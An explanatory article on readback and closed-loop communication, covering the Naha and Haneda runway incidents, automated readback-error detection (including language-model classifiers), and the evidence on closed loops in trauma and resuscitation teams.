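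The tower controller had already cleared JA01AJ, an AirAsia Japan Airbus on a test flight, to land on runway 18. The crew of B2332, a China Eastern Airbus bound for Shanghai, switched to her frequency too late to hear that clearance, then called her for the first time. She told them to hold short of runway 18 and report when ready. All three pilots in the cockpit thought she said "line up and wait", which tells an aircraft to enter the runway and wait there for take-off clearance.

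| Time | Event | JA01AJ's distance from the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 13:23:23 | Controller tells B2332 to hold short | |
| 13:23:30 | B2332 reads back "line up and wait" | 3.5 nautical miles |
| 13:23:50 | B2332 crosses the holding line | 2.7 nautical miles |
| 13:23:58 | B2332 reports that it is ready | |
| 13:24:01 | Controller tells JA01AJ to abandon its landing | 2.1 nautical miles |

The pilot's error was in the readback's opening phrase, which was indistinct. The rest, "runway one eight, report ready", fitted either instruction. The controller was holding her headset in her hand and listening through a loudspeaker. A second loudspeaker, carrying the ground-control frequency, played another pilot's readback, which overlapped the start of B2332's by 1.2 seconds. The controller told investigators that B2332's reply was unclear but sounded like "Hold short of Runway 18, report when ready."

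The Japan Transport Safety Board thinks it somewhat likely that the controller blamed the overlap for the unclear sound and assumed she was hearing her own words repeated. Japanese procedures already required controllers to say "read back hold short instructions" if the readback of a hold-short instruction was missing or unclear. But the rule only helps a controller who realises that the readback was unclear.

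Her effort to be clear may even have contributed to the mishearing. She stressed the words "hold short" because B2332 belonged to a foreign airline. Her headset's voice tube pointed straight at her mouth, so her breath made a popping noise on the recording, most prominently on those two words. The board could not establish how the words sounded in the cockpit, because the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten that part of the flight.

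Her silence misled the crew. The captain and first officer both told investigators they had gone ahead without a correction from the tower. Having three pilots gave little extra protection, since they had all listened to the same transmission and agreed on what it meant. They also did not see JA01AJ on its approach, although visibility was at least 35 km and its landing lights were on. The board suspects they were not expecting an arrival because they believed they had permission to enter the runway. The captain learned of the mistake only after arriving in Shanghai.

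The controller discovered the problem when B2332 reported ready, half a minute after the readback, and she looked for the aircraft. JA01AJ climbed away from about 770 feet. The board classed the event under ICAO's scheme as one with ample time or distance to avoid a collision.

Afterwards, Naha's air traffic office asked controllers to use their headsets whenever possible, and to mention relevant traffic when telling an aircraft to hold short. The traffic information helps a crew check that they heard the instruction correctly. If B2332's pilots had heard that another aircraft was about to land, "line up and wait" should have sounded strange to them. The transport ministry also decided to install lights that warn pilots when a runway is in use, even if they have misheard the controller.

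### How software checks a readback

Software has one advantage over the controller, in that it doesn't have to plan the next transmission while listening. The most thorough early work came from HAAWAII, a European project that built a "readback error detection assistant" and tested it on recordings from Iceland's en route airspace. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2022), describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

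1. Speech recognition turns the controller's and the pilot's transmissions into text.
2. The software identifies the call sign in each. It can use radar and flight-plan data to narrow down the possibilities.
3. It extracts each command, with its value and any conditions, and rewrites it in a standard form.
4. It compares the pilot's commands with the controller's.
5. If they differ, or the pilot does not reply, it alerts the controller, unless the controller is already correcting the error.

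The third step is necessary because a correct readback often uses different words. The controller may tell "speed bird two zero zero zero" to reduce to "one eight zero knots", and the pilot may answer "one eighty" and give the callsign as "speed bird two thousand". A program that compared only the words would raise a false alarm. In standard form, both transmissions give the same aircraft a speed of 180.

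When the software converts an instruction into commands, it must also keep any conditions the controller attached. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, gives an example in which a controller tells a Lufthansa flight, "after dexon descend ten thousand feet or below reduce two twenty". The software turns this into one command to descend to 10,000 feet or below after passing the point DEXON, and another to fly at a speed of 220, with a note that the controller gave no unit.

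The comparison also has to tolerate some differences in wording. Helmke and colleagues let a pilot leave out a unit, or answer a "reduce" command by stating the speed, but they do not accept "left" for "right". A lenient program will miss the ambiguous "270" that sent an aircraft down to the wrong level in the previous section, while a strict one will alert the controller to much of what pilots normally say. Even a perfect comparison of the two transmissions will not catch a controller's wrong instruction if the pilot repeats it correctly.

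Pilots' speech was the main difficulty. On the Icelandic recordings, the speech recogniser got 2.9% of controllers' words wrong and 10.4% of pilots'. The software then correctly extracted 92% of controllers' commands but only 71% of pilots'. When the researchers gave the software perfect manual transcripts, the figure for pilots rose to 88%. Perfect speech recognition would recover more than half of the lost commands, but the software would still miss some because pilots shorten what they say so much.

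These figures are for a program that follows hand-written rules, so its developers have to anticipate what people will say. One Icelandic controller's instruction included the words "on conversion", which meant that the crew should change speed only when they switched from Mach number to indicated airspeed, perhaps twenty minutes later. The program ignored the phrase until somebody added it by hand. The team also trained a neural network to extract commands from examples. The network should be easier to adapt to a new airport, but it found only 66% of the Icelandic pilots' commands and sometimes produced nonsense from simple instructions.

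### What the tests have measured

Together, HAAWAII's rule-based and machine-learning detectors found 81% of the readback errors in a set of real Icelandic recordings. The team then asked six Icelandic controllers to produce artificial errors that would be hard to detect. The system found 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 11%. Helmke and colleagues use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that were wrong. The share of correct readbacks that set off an alert could be much lower or higher than 11%.

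Genuine errors were too rare to train the neural network. In a presentation for SESAR, the European air traffic research programme behind HAAWAII, the team says it checked 2,000 exchanges and ended up with 87 samples. It then generated 79,000 artificial pairs of transmissions with errors of eight kinds, plus 50,000 without errors. About 61% of these examples contained an error, compared with at most a few per cent in real traffic.

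Four years later, *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model, Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. A smaller classifier first predicts whether the readback is correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard, or whether the exchange isn't a readback. The language model receives this prediction and up to four similar examples of each kind. It then has to identify the purpose and values of both transmissions before giving its own answer.

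Together, the classifier and the language model assigned 91% of 1,140 test exchanges to the right category. The classifier alone got 87% right, and the language model got 74% right without the classifier's guesses. Adding the language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising the share labelled correctly from 72% to 91%. Many of these differed from a correct readback by only a digit, which the classifier tended to miss.

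The test was easier than real use in two ways. Trained controllers had transcribed the Chinese recordings, so the system did not have to cope with speech-recognition errors. The researchers had also made the faulty readbacks, about 44% of the test exchanges, by altering correct ones. They removed required items from some, changed safety-critical items in others and rephrased the rest. Real mistakes may be harder to catch, for example when a pilot hesitates, corrects half the readback and stops.

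Deng and colleagues also report recall of 93–100% for high-risk messages such as take-off clearances and altitude changes. Recall normally means the share of real errors that a system finds, but these figures probably don't measure that. For all seven types of message, recall equals overall accuracy to two decimal places, as happens when one averages recall over every category, including correct readbacks, in proportion to its size. The 91% for incorrect readbacks is a better guide to how many dangerous errors the system caught. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which a controller would need to know before using the system.

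An alert also has to arrive before the aircraft turns or climbs. With an even smaller language model, the system took 3.17 seconds on average and its accuracy fell to 88%. Deng and colleagues compare that time with the 4.7 seconds an aircraft takes on average to respond. The difference leaves about a second and a half for speech recognition, which the test left out, and for the controller to react, so some corrections would come after the aircraft had begun to turn or climb.

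Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a language model that takes speech directly as input. It was trained to transcribe the speech, label the speaker as pilot or controller, and mark the call sign, command and value. On real recordings of Czech-accented English, it got 16.7% of words wrong and labeled the speaker correctly 96.6% of the time.

Marking the important items proved harder. The model marked everything correctly in 21 of 56 test samples. Its F1 scores were 0.955 for call signs, 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of items a system finds with the share of its findings that are right. Chung blames much of this on inconsistent labels in the test data. In one example, the reference answer was "at one four knots" and the model lost credit for "one four knots". That is a fair complaint, but a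 readback check has to compare commands and values, and it would take a new test with better labels to find out how good the model is.

Chung demonstrated the readback check on two exchanges. In one, the pilot correctly repeated a radio frequency. In the other, a controller told an aircraft to descend to flight level 110, the pilot read back 130, and the check caught the error by comparing the extracted values. These examples show that the method can work, but two are too few to estimate its detection or false-alarm rate. Chung also cites a 2024 comparison in which people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an older automated system with 59.9%. Neither 2026 study tried one of the strongest current models as the detector, so newer software may well do better.

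### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Even if a detector looks accurate in a test, most of its alerts to controllers can be false. Suppose, hypothetically, that pilots make 1,000 readbacks, eight of which contain an error, and that the software detects 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct readbacks. It would flag about seven errors and about 20 correct readbacks.

- It flags 7.2 of the eight errors on average (8 × 0.90).
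- It also flags 19.8 of the 992 correct readbacks (992 × 0.02).
- The controller therefore gets about 27 alerts, of which about seven are true.

Nearly three alerts in four are false, because there are 124 correct readbacks for every wrong one. Even a small percentage of the correct readbacks outnumbers the errors. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Correct readbacks wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
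|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9 | 78% |
| 1% | 17 | 42% |
| 2% | 27 | 27% |
| 5% | 57 | 13% |

This is also why HAAWAII's 11% share of false alerts would be hard to match in ordinary work. For 89% of the alerts in this example to be true, the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than one of the 992 correct readbacks. Controllers in the HAAWAII trial made errors on purpose, which makes it much easier to keep the share of false alerts low.

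The controller would have caught some of the seven errors anyway. If controllers catch 66% on their own, the average on the US tapes, they miss about 2.7 of the eight. The software detects 90% of those, or about 2.4. The controller therefore gets 27 alerts to catch about 2.4 errors that would otherwise have been missed, or about 11 alerts for each.

The software may still be worthwhile. At about one readback error an hour on one frequency, it would interrupt the controller three or four times an hour and catch an otherwise missed error about every three hours. Over eight errors, or roughly eight hours, the number that nobody catches would fall from 2.7 to 0.3 if the controller acted on every true alert.

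The software could interrupt less often by waiting to see whether the controller corrects the error, as HAAWAII's design does. This would remove nearly five true alerts about errors that the controller had already caught. The remaining 22 alerts would include the same 2.4 new catches, so a smaller share of alerts, only about one in nine, would be true. Helmke and colleagues warn that controllers will probably start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

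The benefit also depends on controllers listening as carefully as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they come to rely on the software and catch only 50% of errors themselves, and that frequent false alarms lead them to act on only 30% of its correct alerts about the errors they miss. Together, they and the software would then catch 63.5% of errors, slightly fewer than the controllers caught alone. A trial that measured only the software's detection rate would not show this effect.

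Software and controllers will sometimes miss the same errors, since a faint or garbled transmission is difficult for both. At Naha, software connected to the tower frequency would not have picked up the other loudspeaker, but the pilot's opening words were also hard to make out on the recording. A program that alerts only when it recognises a wrong command might have missed the error, while one that alerts whenever it does not detect "hold short" would probably have caught it. The second program would also raise more false alarms when pilots said the right words indistinctly.

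## Closing the loop in a resuscitation team

Members of a resuscitation team share a room, so a doctor who gives an order can see the nurse who must carry it out. In other ways, communication is harder for them than for a pilot and a controller. A trauma team often has seven to twelve members, according to *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (2024), a study of real and simulated trauma care. Outside specialist centres, hospitals often assemble the team only when a patient needs it. Several people may talk at once, and nobody has a call sign.

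### One drug order from start to finish

Suppose a patient with a crushed leg is in severe pain, and the team leader decides on fentanyl, a strong opioid. The leader looks at a nurse and says, "Sam, give 50 micrograms of fentanyl IV", meaning into a vein. Sam replies, "50 micrograms of fentanyl IV." The leader says "Correct", and Sam injects the drug. Sam then announces, "50 micrograms of fentanyl given", and another nurse writes down the dose and the time.

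The loop closes when the leader says "Correct". Sam's later announcement is a new call-out that tells the leader the drug is in the patient. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (2025), Ryan, Williams and colleagues write that nurses should ideally speak both before and after carrying out an order. They did not see this happen in 23 months of observations at a trauma centre in Milwaukee.

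Ryan and colleagues call a drug order complete if it includes the drug's name, dose and route. Written orders should contain much more, such as how often to give the drug and what to monitor. The researchers left these out because a trauma team stays at the bedside, watches the drug work and takes the order to mean a single dose, given now.

Leaders seldom gave complete drug orders. Of 163 orders, 74% included the name, 62% the dose and 18% the route, and only 14% included all three. The paper gives "Give another 50 mcg" as an example of an order without a name, which works only if everyone remembers which drug was given last. The missing routes probably mattered least, since teams tend to assume that a drug goes into a vein. Ignoring the route, 58% of the orders were complete, with both the name and the dose.

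Missing units are more worrying. The observer began noting units partway through the study, and heard a unit in only 4 of 100 orders. A nurse can fairly safely guess that "50 of fentanyl" means micrograms. The unit is harder to guess for adrenaline, because doctors give it in milligrams for a cardiac arrest and in micrograms for low blood pressure.

A check-back doesn't fill these gaps unless the nurse adds what the leader left out. Nurses repeated 111 of the drug orders, but only 23 orders were complete, so at least 88 of the check-backs were for incomplete orders. For blood, nurses repeated 13 of 21 orders, and none of the 21 was complete. If the leader says "Hang a unit of blood" and the nurse repeats it exactly, nobody has chosen between O negative and O positive, so asking "O negative?" would help more. The Milwaukee hospital began the study after a young woman with O-negative blood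 received O-positive blood following an incomplete order, which can cause her to make antibodies that harm a baby in a later pregnancy.

### Orders to nobody and loops left open

If the leader says only "Can we get some fentanyl?", each nurse may assume that another will fetch it, or two may each prepare a dose. For *Closed loop communication in the trauma bay* (Bhangu, Notario and colleagues, 2022), two reviewers watched videos of 55 trauma cases in Toronto and found that loops often stayed open when the speaker had not addressed anyone in particular. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training* (2024) describes the same problem among nursing and medical students in simulated emergencies. Some leaders did not clearly assign their instructions, and some nursing students gave no confirmation.

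A leader needs to know team members' names to address instructions to them by name. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* (2023), a review, therefore recommends a briefing before the patient arrives, at which people learn each other's names and take on roles. Eye contact can also show who should act, though a surgeon may be unable to look up while operating.

Now suppose Sam hears "fifteen" instead of "fifty" and checks back "15 micrograms of fentanyl IV". The leader has turned to examine the patient's chest and says nothing. Sam gives 15 micrograms, and the patient stays in pain. Sam would have asked again if the leader always said "Correct", but has little reason to find the silence odd if the leader says it only half the time. The third step therefore protects patients best when leaders confirm every check-back, even those that are obviously right.

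Marzuki, Rohde and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-loop communication during out-of-hospital resuscitation*, doubt that teams always need the third step. They studied 20 real cardiac arrests outside hospital, in each case covering the first five minutes after a paramedic specially trained in leading resuscitations arrived. None of the teams used the full loop consistently, and they often stopped after the check-back. Marzuki and colleagues point out that a leader in this setting can immediately see how people respond. This is convincing for an order such as "start compressions", since the leader can watch the paramedic's hands, but less so for drugs, because many injections are clear liquids and the leader cannot see from across a bed whether the syringe holds 15 micrograms or 50.

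A check-back can also come too late. Ryan and colleagues noted the timing for 60 orders, and in 34 of them the nurse repeated the order only after giving the drug or blood. By then the leader can respond to a mistake but can't prevent it. The late repetition still confirms that the treatment was given, but until it comes, the leader doesn't know whether anyone heard the order and may repeat it.

### What the guidance asks for

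StatPearls (2026), an online reference for clinicians, tells the sender to use the receiver's name when possible, and the receiver to ask about anything unclear. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* adds that the receiver should confirm when the task is done. Instructors teach closed-loop communication in Advanced Trauma Life Support, Advanced Cardiovascular Life Support and AHRQ's TeamSTEPPS, so most people on a resuscitation team have probably come across it.

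The EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *Closed-Loop Communication in Emergency Care*, a US resource on emergency care for children, also recommends working on closed loops in team training, simulations and debriefings. Some guidance makes only modest claims for the method. For example, *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (2025) reports that a veterinary initiative on resuscitation suggests closed loops "may enhance team performance".

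There is much less guidance on what an order should contain. ICAO lists the items that a pilot must read back, but Ryan and colleagues found no clear standard for a spoken order in a resuscitation, so their hospital had to write its own. If a course teaches people to repeat orders but doesn't teach leaders what to put in them, teams will often accurately repeat incomplete orders such as "Give another 50", which leaves out the drug and the unit.

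### How often teams close the loop

People can only repeat an order they have heard. In 2005, Bergs and colleagues studied how audible communication was in video recordings of more than 200 trauma resuscitations. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, *Communication during trauma resuscitation* (2009), physicians' communication was audible about half the time and understandable less often. Ryan and colleagues give the audible share as 56% in their discussion, but as 16% in their introduction, for a 2005 study that must be the same one. The 56% figure fits the AHRQ summary.

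Later studies found that more orders were audible. In Milwaukee, an observer standing within five feet of the leader could hear 78% of drug orders. In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2017), El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues could hear 96% of leaders' orders on video from a US children's trauma centre. These figures depend heavily on where the microphone or observer is, and an order that an observer misses may still reach the right person. Ryan and colleagues, for example, scored an order as inaudible if the pharmacist brought a drug that the observer had not heard anyone request.

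The best-known simulation figures come from *Communication in interdisciplinary teams* (Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2013), which recorded 16 trauma teams in northern Sweden as they treated a mannequin with severe bleeding. Each team had six hospital staff in their usual roles. The researchers had asked everyone to watch a five-minute video beforehand that stressed the importance of closed loops, but the teams still made 319 call-outs and closed only 45 loops, fewer than three per team. Staff who had taken at least two structured trauma courses began about three times as many closed loops as those who had taken none (95% interval 1.2 to 8.2 times). Earlier practice with a patient simulator made no measurable difference.

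Real teams in Norway did better. Gjøvikli and Valeberg (2023), in *Closed-Loop Communication in Interprofessional Emergency Teams*, observed 60 emergency teams at one hospital, focusing on their 120 anaesthesia staff. Of 1,626 call-outs, 45% led to a closed loop. Loops closed more often when the sender made eye contact and when the call-out was a drug order. They also closed more often in cardiac arrest teams than in trauma teams.

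These studies do not all mean the same thing by a closed loop:

| Study | Teams | What counted as a closed loop | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Härgestam and colleagues | Simulated trauma, Sweden | Call-out, check-back and confirmation | 14% of call-outs |
| El-Shafy and colleagues | Real paediatric trauma, US | Audible order to a particular person, check-back and acknowledgement | 26% of leaders' orders |
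| Gjøvikli and Valeberg | Real emergencies, Norway | Probably all three steps | 45% of call-outs |
| Ryan and colleagues | Real adult trauma, US | Repetition of the order, even after the drug was in | 74% of drug orders |

The Norwegian entry says "probably" because AHRQ PSNet reports that the researchers counted confirmations as well as check-backs, which suggests that they required both.

The Milwaukee figure is the highest, and it has the loosest definition. If the timing of the 60 orders was typical, only about 32% of drug orders there had a check-back early enough to stop a mistake (74% × 26/60). Definitions can't explain the gap between Sweden and Norway if both required a confirmation. Part of that gap could come from a different mix of call-outs. Härgestam's team counted observations as well as orders, and a nurse who calls out a pulse rate may not expect anybody to repeat it. Drug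 orders, which people repeat more often, may have made up more of the Norwegian total.

Simulations may also show teams at their best. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* examined everything that trauma team members said and found some part of a closed loop in 7.7% of utterances in simulations and 3.6% in real care. These percentages are low because the total includes every remark, but the difference suggests that people use the method less outside training.

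### Does closing the loop save time?

El-Shafy and colleagues provide the most-cited evidence that closing the loop speeds up the team's work. They filmed every trauma team activation at the children's centre from January to September 2016. Two reviewers found 387 spoken orders from team leaders in 89 videos and timed each to completion, which took 3.85 minutes on average. Orders in a closed loop had a hazard ratio of 3.6 (95% interval 2.5 to 5.3), meaning that at any given moment, an order still waiting was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if it belonged to a closed loop. El-Shafy and colleagues describe these orders as completed "3.6 times sooner", which is not quite the same thing, but the difference was clearly large.

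It is much less clear that repetition caused the time saving. By the definition in the table, a closed loop had to begin with an order to a particular person. Only 126 of the 387 orders did, and 101 of these became closed loops. Of the other 286 orders, only 25 were addressed to a particular person. The researchers were therefore mostly comparing orders that had a specific recipient with orders that did not. Naming the recipient might have saved much of the time, even if he or she had then carried out the order silently.

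Leaders may also take more care over urgent orders, which people would hurry to complete anyway. If some nurses spoke only after finishing the task, as in Milwaukee, fast completion would have led to the check-back rather than resulted from it. An experiment could separate these explanations by having leaders name the recipient every time and asking only some teams to check back.

StatPearls describes a study of simulated obstetric emergencies with a similar result to El-Shafy's video study. Teams that used call-outs and closed loops gave magnesium sooner to a patient with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. This is also a correlation, and well-organised teams probably both communicate clearly and work quickly.

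### Sixteen teams and eight decisions

In *Trauma teams and time to early management*, Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2016) reanalysed their 16 Swedish sessions to see how long each team took to decide on surgery. Eight teams decided after 239 to 770 seconds, and the other eight had not decided when the 15-minute session ended.

Each additional closed loop started by the leader was associated with a faster decision (hazard ratio 3.88, 95% interval 1.02 to 14.69). Slower decisions were associated with each additional loop started by another team member (hazard ratio 0.23, interval 0.08 to 0.71) and each call-out by another team member (hazard ratio 0.82, interval 0.71 to 0.96).

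The interval for leaders ranges from almost no effect to a nearly fifteenfold one. The researchers also used a stepwise procedure to narrow about 15 possible explanations, including experience, leadership style and gender, to three. With only eight decisions, such a procedure can easily pick out differences that arose by chance, and one more team could have changed which explanations were kept.

The paper lists the totals for each team, which allow a simpler comparison:

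| Average per team | Eight teams that decided | Eight teams that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call-outs | 17 | 23 |
| Closed loops | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Teams that reached a decision closed half as many loops as those that did not. The fastest team made nine call-outs and closed one loop. The two teams that closed the most loops, seven each, did not reach a decision. These totals combine loops begun by leaders and by others, so they don't contradict the result for leaders, but they show that it depends heavily on separating the two.

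The leader's and the team's counts may overlap. The paper's methods section describes the team's count as loops begun "within the teams", which could include the leader's own. If it does, each extra loop begun by the leader raises both counts, and the combined hazard ratio is about 0.9 (3.88 × 0.23), which would leave no apparent benefit from the leader's loops.

### Can a team communicate too much?

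Härgestam and colleagues suggest communication overload as one explanation for the slower decisions. If everyone calls out, checks back and debates the options, people may hear conflicting instructions and the leader may struggle to lead. Härgestam and colleagues also think the full three-step loop can be inconvenient in an emergency and that hospitals may need to adapt it.

A six-word check-back followed by "Correct" takes about three seconds. A Swedish team made about 20 call-outs in a 15-minute session, so closing every loop would have taken roughly a minute. Interruption is probably a bigger problem than the time taken. The check-back may come while the anaesthetist is listening to the patient's breathing, or while two other people are trying to close their own loops.

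The slower decisions could have caused the talking, since a good nurse speaks up repeatedly when a leader hesitates over a patient who is bleeding to death. The counts don't separate this nurse from one who keeps making irrelevant remarks, and Härgestam and colleagues themselves cite research that links speaking up with better safety. In 2013 they treated frequent closed loops among team members as a good sign, and found more of them under leaders who discussed and negotiated. But in 2016 they found that loops begun by members were associated with delay.

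The overload objection is a reason to use closed loops selectively, but it hardly justifies asking team members to keep quiet. A full loop makes most sense for drugs and blood, where a mistake can do serious harm and the leader can't easily see it. It isn't needed when someone reads out a normal pulse rate. Leaders can also choose a suitable moment to ask for other people's concerns. Weller, Torrie and colleagues (2014), in *Improving team information sharing with a structured call-out in anaesthetic emergencies*, devised a call-out in which the leader stops the team, tells everyone the problem, gives an assessment, a plan and the priorities, and then invites ideas. This takes longer than a single order, but it gathers many separate remarks into one conversation that everyone can hear.

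### Do people remember more and make fewer errors?

The most direct evidence on whether information gets through comes from 88 simulated crises. Researchers gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient, then staged an emergency in which the staff had to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. Each time someone mentioned one of the facts, the researchers noted how the anaesthetist responded, then compared this with whether he or she turned out to know it. Anaesthetists who read a fact back were 8.3 times as likely to know it as those who said nothing. Those who answered in some other way, such as "okay", were 3.2 times as likely.

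These are probably odds ratios. If they were ratios of probabilities, the anaesthetists could have known at most 12% of the facts they did not respond to. Either way, the gap between reading back and staying silent is large. That makes sense, because repeating a fact requires attention and rehearses it once. But nobody told the anaesthetists which facts to read back, so they may have repeated the ones they thought important, which they would have remembered anyway. A stronger test would choose at random which facts they read back.

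El-Shafy and colleagues conclude that closed-loop communication prevents medical errors, but they measured time rather than errors. None of the hospital studies above reports how often a check-back was wrong, or how often the leader noticed. The aviation researchers counted both, which is how we know that US controllers corrected about two thirds of readback errors in the 1990s. Without similar counts from hospitals, we can't say how reliably a leader's confirmation catches errors.

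StatPearls cites a study of 39 paediatric trauma resuscitations that found about 337 errors. The teams failed to acknowledge or make up for more than half of them. Many of the errors may have had nothing to do with a misheard order, so the number is only a very loose upper limit on what check-backs could prevent.

In one of the student simulations described earlier, the student leader was unsure how often to give adrenaline and asked the others. One nursing student thought every three to five minutes, and another pointed out that it was still too early for the next dose. The team discussed the timing because the leader admitted being unsure, whereas a check-back of the words "give adrenaline" would not have raised the question of when the last dose was given.

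Recent research has mostly added correlations. *Unravelling technical domain barriers and non-technical skill barriers among interprofessional teams* (2026), a survey of staff who respond to cardiac arrests in hospital, found that a lack of closed-loop communication predicted poor scores for non-technical skills. The result is partly circular because communication is a non-technical skill. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (2025), a systematic review, includes a simulation study in which leaders' scores for communication and teamwork correlated at 0.60 with the scores of their whole teams. Some of that correlation arises because the leader is part of the team.

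### Effects on patients

Experiments have mainly tested how to get people to close more loops. One method is to blindfold the team leader during training. A leader who can't see whether a nurse has picked up the syringe has to name the nurse and listen for the answer. Scicchitano, Stark and colleagues tried this with new doctors and reported the result in their title, *Blindfolding Improves Communication in Inexperienced Residents Undergoing ACLS Training*. *A Blindfolded Pediatric Trauma Simulation and Its Effect on Communication* (Lopez de Alda, Patel and colleagues, 2021) studied the same idea by randomising doctors in a simulation of paediatric trauma. Such trials can show that a training method changes how people talk, but because they use mannequins, they can't show whether it helps patients.

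The evidence on real patients concerns team training as a whole. *What Is the Clinical Evidence Supporting Trauma Team Training (TTT)* (2019), a systematic review, found that patients reached the CT scanner and the operating theatre sooner after staff had taken trauma team courses, but found no statistically significant fall in deaths. The courses also cover leadership, roles and medical priorities, so the faster care can't be credited to closed-loop communication alone.

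One study in the review, by Capella and colleagues, reported that mortality fell from 13.1% to 8.5% after training, but the fall could have been chance (p = 0.12). A trial would need about 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and more if it randomised whole teams or hospitals. Closed loops are only one part of the training and probably have a smaller effect on deaths than the whole, so a trial of loops alone would have to be larger. Wrong doses and missed orders are much more common than deaths, so a trial that used them as outcomes could be far smaller.

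## When the readback is correct and the understanding is not

A controller can correct a readback only if something in it sounds wrong. At Naha the pilot said the wrong words, though indistinctly. In other incidents the pilot repeats the instruction accurately, so the controller has nothing to correct, but the aircraft still ends up where it should not be. Cardosi and colleagues had no separate category for this and counted pilots' misunderstandings among the 10% of errors of other kinds.

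### "Number one" at Haneda

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 with six crew was taxiing for take-off at Haneda airport in Tokyo, carrying relief supplies after the previous day's earthquake on the Noto Peninsula. A faulty generator had delayed it, and the captain wanted to hurry. Aviation Week's *Dash 8 Entered Runway Without Permission Before Haneda Accident, ATC Transcript Shows* quotes the radio exchange. The controller said, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." The crew replied, "Taxi to holding point C5 JA722A, number one, thank you."

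The Dash 8 went past the holding point, the place on a taxiway where an aircraft stops before the runway. It lined up on the runway and stopped. A Japan Airlines Airbus A350 then landed and ran into it. Five of the six people on the Dash 8 died. All 379 on the Airbus escaped before fire destroyed it.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) gives most of these times, and the transcript gives the time of the readback:

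| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | Controller clears the Airbus to land on runway 34R |
| 17:45:14 | Controller tells the Dash 8 that it is number one and should taxi to holding point C5 |
| 17:45:19 | Dash 8 reads this back correctly |
| 17:45:41 | First officer turns the anti-collision lights white, an item on the checklist for after clearance to enter the runway |
| 17:46:13 | Dash 8 crosses the holding line |
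| 17:46:46 | Dash 8 is lined up on the runway |
| 17:47:27 | Airbus hits the Dash 8 |

The captain, who survived, remembered a different instruction from the one the tower had given: "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are Number one". He also remembered a take-off clearance that the tower never gave. He placed it at about the time when the coast guard's base was calling him on another frequency about the next leg of the trip.

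His account of his reasoning helps explain the first memory. He had expected to take off after the aircraft ahead of him on the taxiway. Then the tower told him he was number one and sent him to C5, while the others were heading for C1. He had mentioned the relief supplies when he submitted his flight plan, so he concluded that the controllers were giving him priority.

The controller also knew about the supplies but had decided that the flight needed no priority. The controller put the Dash 8 first because of spacing. The next arrival was about 7 nautical miles behind the Airbus. A long-haul jet waiting at C1 could have left turbulence in that arrival's path, but the Dash 8 could leave between the two landings without doing so, and C5 was its nearest entrance. By "number one" the controller meant first to depart, once the Airbus had landed.

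The transmission contained none of this reasoning. The controller had told the Airbus crew that there was a departing aircraft, but did not tell the Dash 8 crew that another aircraft was about to land. The controller was watching the Airbus and preparing to tell the Dash 8 to line up and wait when flames appeared. The captain therefore remembered an instruction that the controller did intend to give, but about two minutes later and after a landing. Repeating "number one" could not reveal the misunderstanding, because both sides agreed that the Dash 8 was next to take off.

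The controller checked the readback, found no error, and then watched the Dash 8 turn towards C5. But an aircraft cleared onto the runway at C5 would have made the same turn. At 17:46:11, two seconds before the Dash 8 crossed the holding line, another controller interrupted with a request about the spacing of later arrivals. According to Jiji Press' *「三つの要因」詳細分析へ 海保機「進入許可」、なぜ認識*, a Japanese news report on the anniversary of the accident, a monitor in the tower was displaying a warning that the Dash 8 was on the runway, but the controller did not notice it.

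### Did the crew mishear?

It is still unclear whether the captain heard "holding point" but took the whole message to mean that he could go, or never registered those words. He may have sincerely believed a memory that he had reconstructed afterwards. The crew knew the phrase. About fourteen minutes before the exchange with the tower, another controller had told them to taxi to holding point T7. The captain read that back, and the two pilots later confirmed it with each other.

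The first officer's part is harder to explain. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes in its second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), that the first officer correctly read back the instruction to go to the holding point, yet also carried out the checklist for an aircraft cleared to enter the runway, which the captain had asked for. Hiroshi Sugie, a former Japan Airlines captain, told Jiji Press that the first officer may have understood the instruction at first and then gone along with a more senior colleague. Or the first officer may have repeated the words correctly while already thinking about take-off.

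In either case, the controller heard one pilot while the other was steering. A readback by the first officer is only indirect evidence of what the captain understood, and its value depends on the two pilots checking with each other. Jiji Press quotes an exchange from the cockpit recording after the tower's instruction: "No problem, right?" "No problem." These words are so general that they could have been about the instruction or about whether enough runway remained for a take-off from C5, which the captain says they also checked.

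The board's second interim report adds other matters for analysis, including the captain's fatigue and his not having flown this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days. The board planned public hearings before finishing its work, and no final report seems to have appeared, so it is still unclear how much each factor contributed. The timeline, the correct readback and the absence of any clearance to enter the runway are much better established.

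### A mistaken instruction, faithfully repeated

The controller at Haneda said what he or she meant to say, but in a Type II hearback error the controller says the wrong thing, the pilot reads it back correctly, and the controller does not notice the mistake. One controller quoted by Cardosi and colleagues issued a clearance with an initial heading of 200 degrees instead of 050. The controller wrote, "The pilot read it back and I missed it on the readback."

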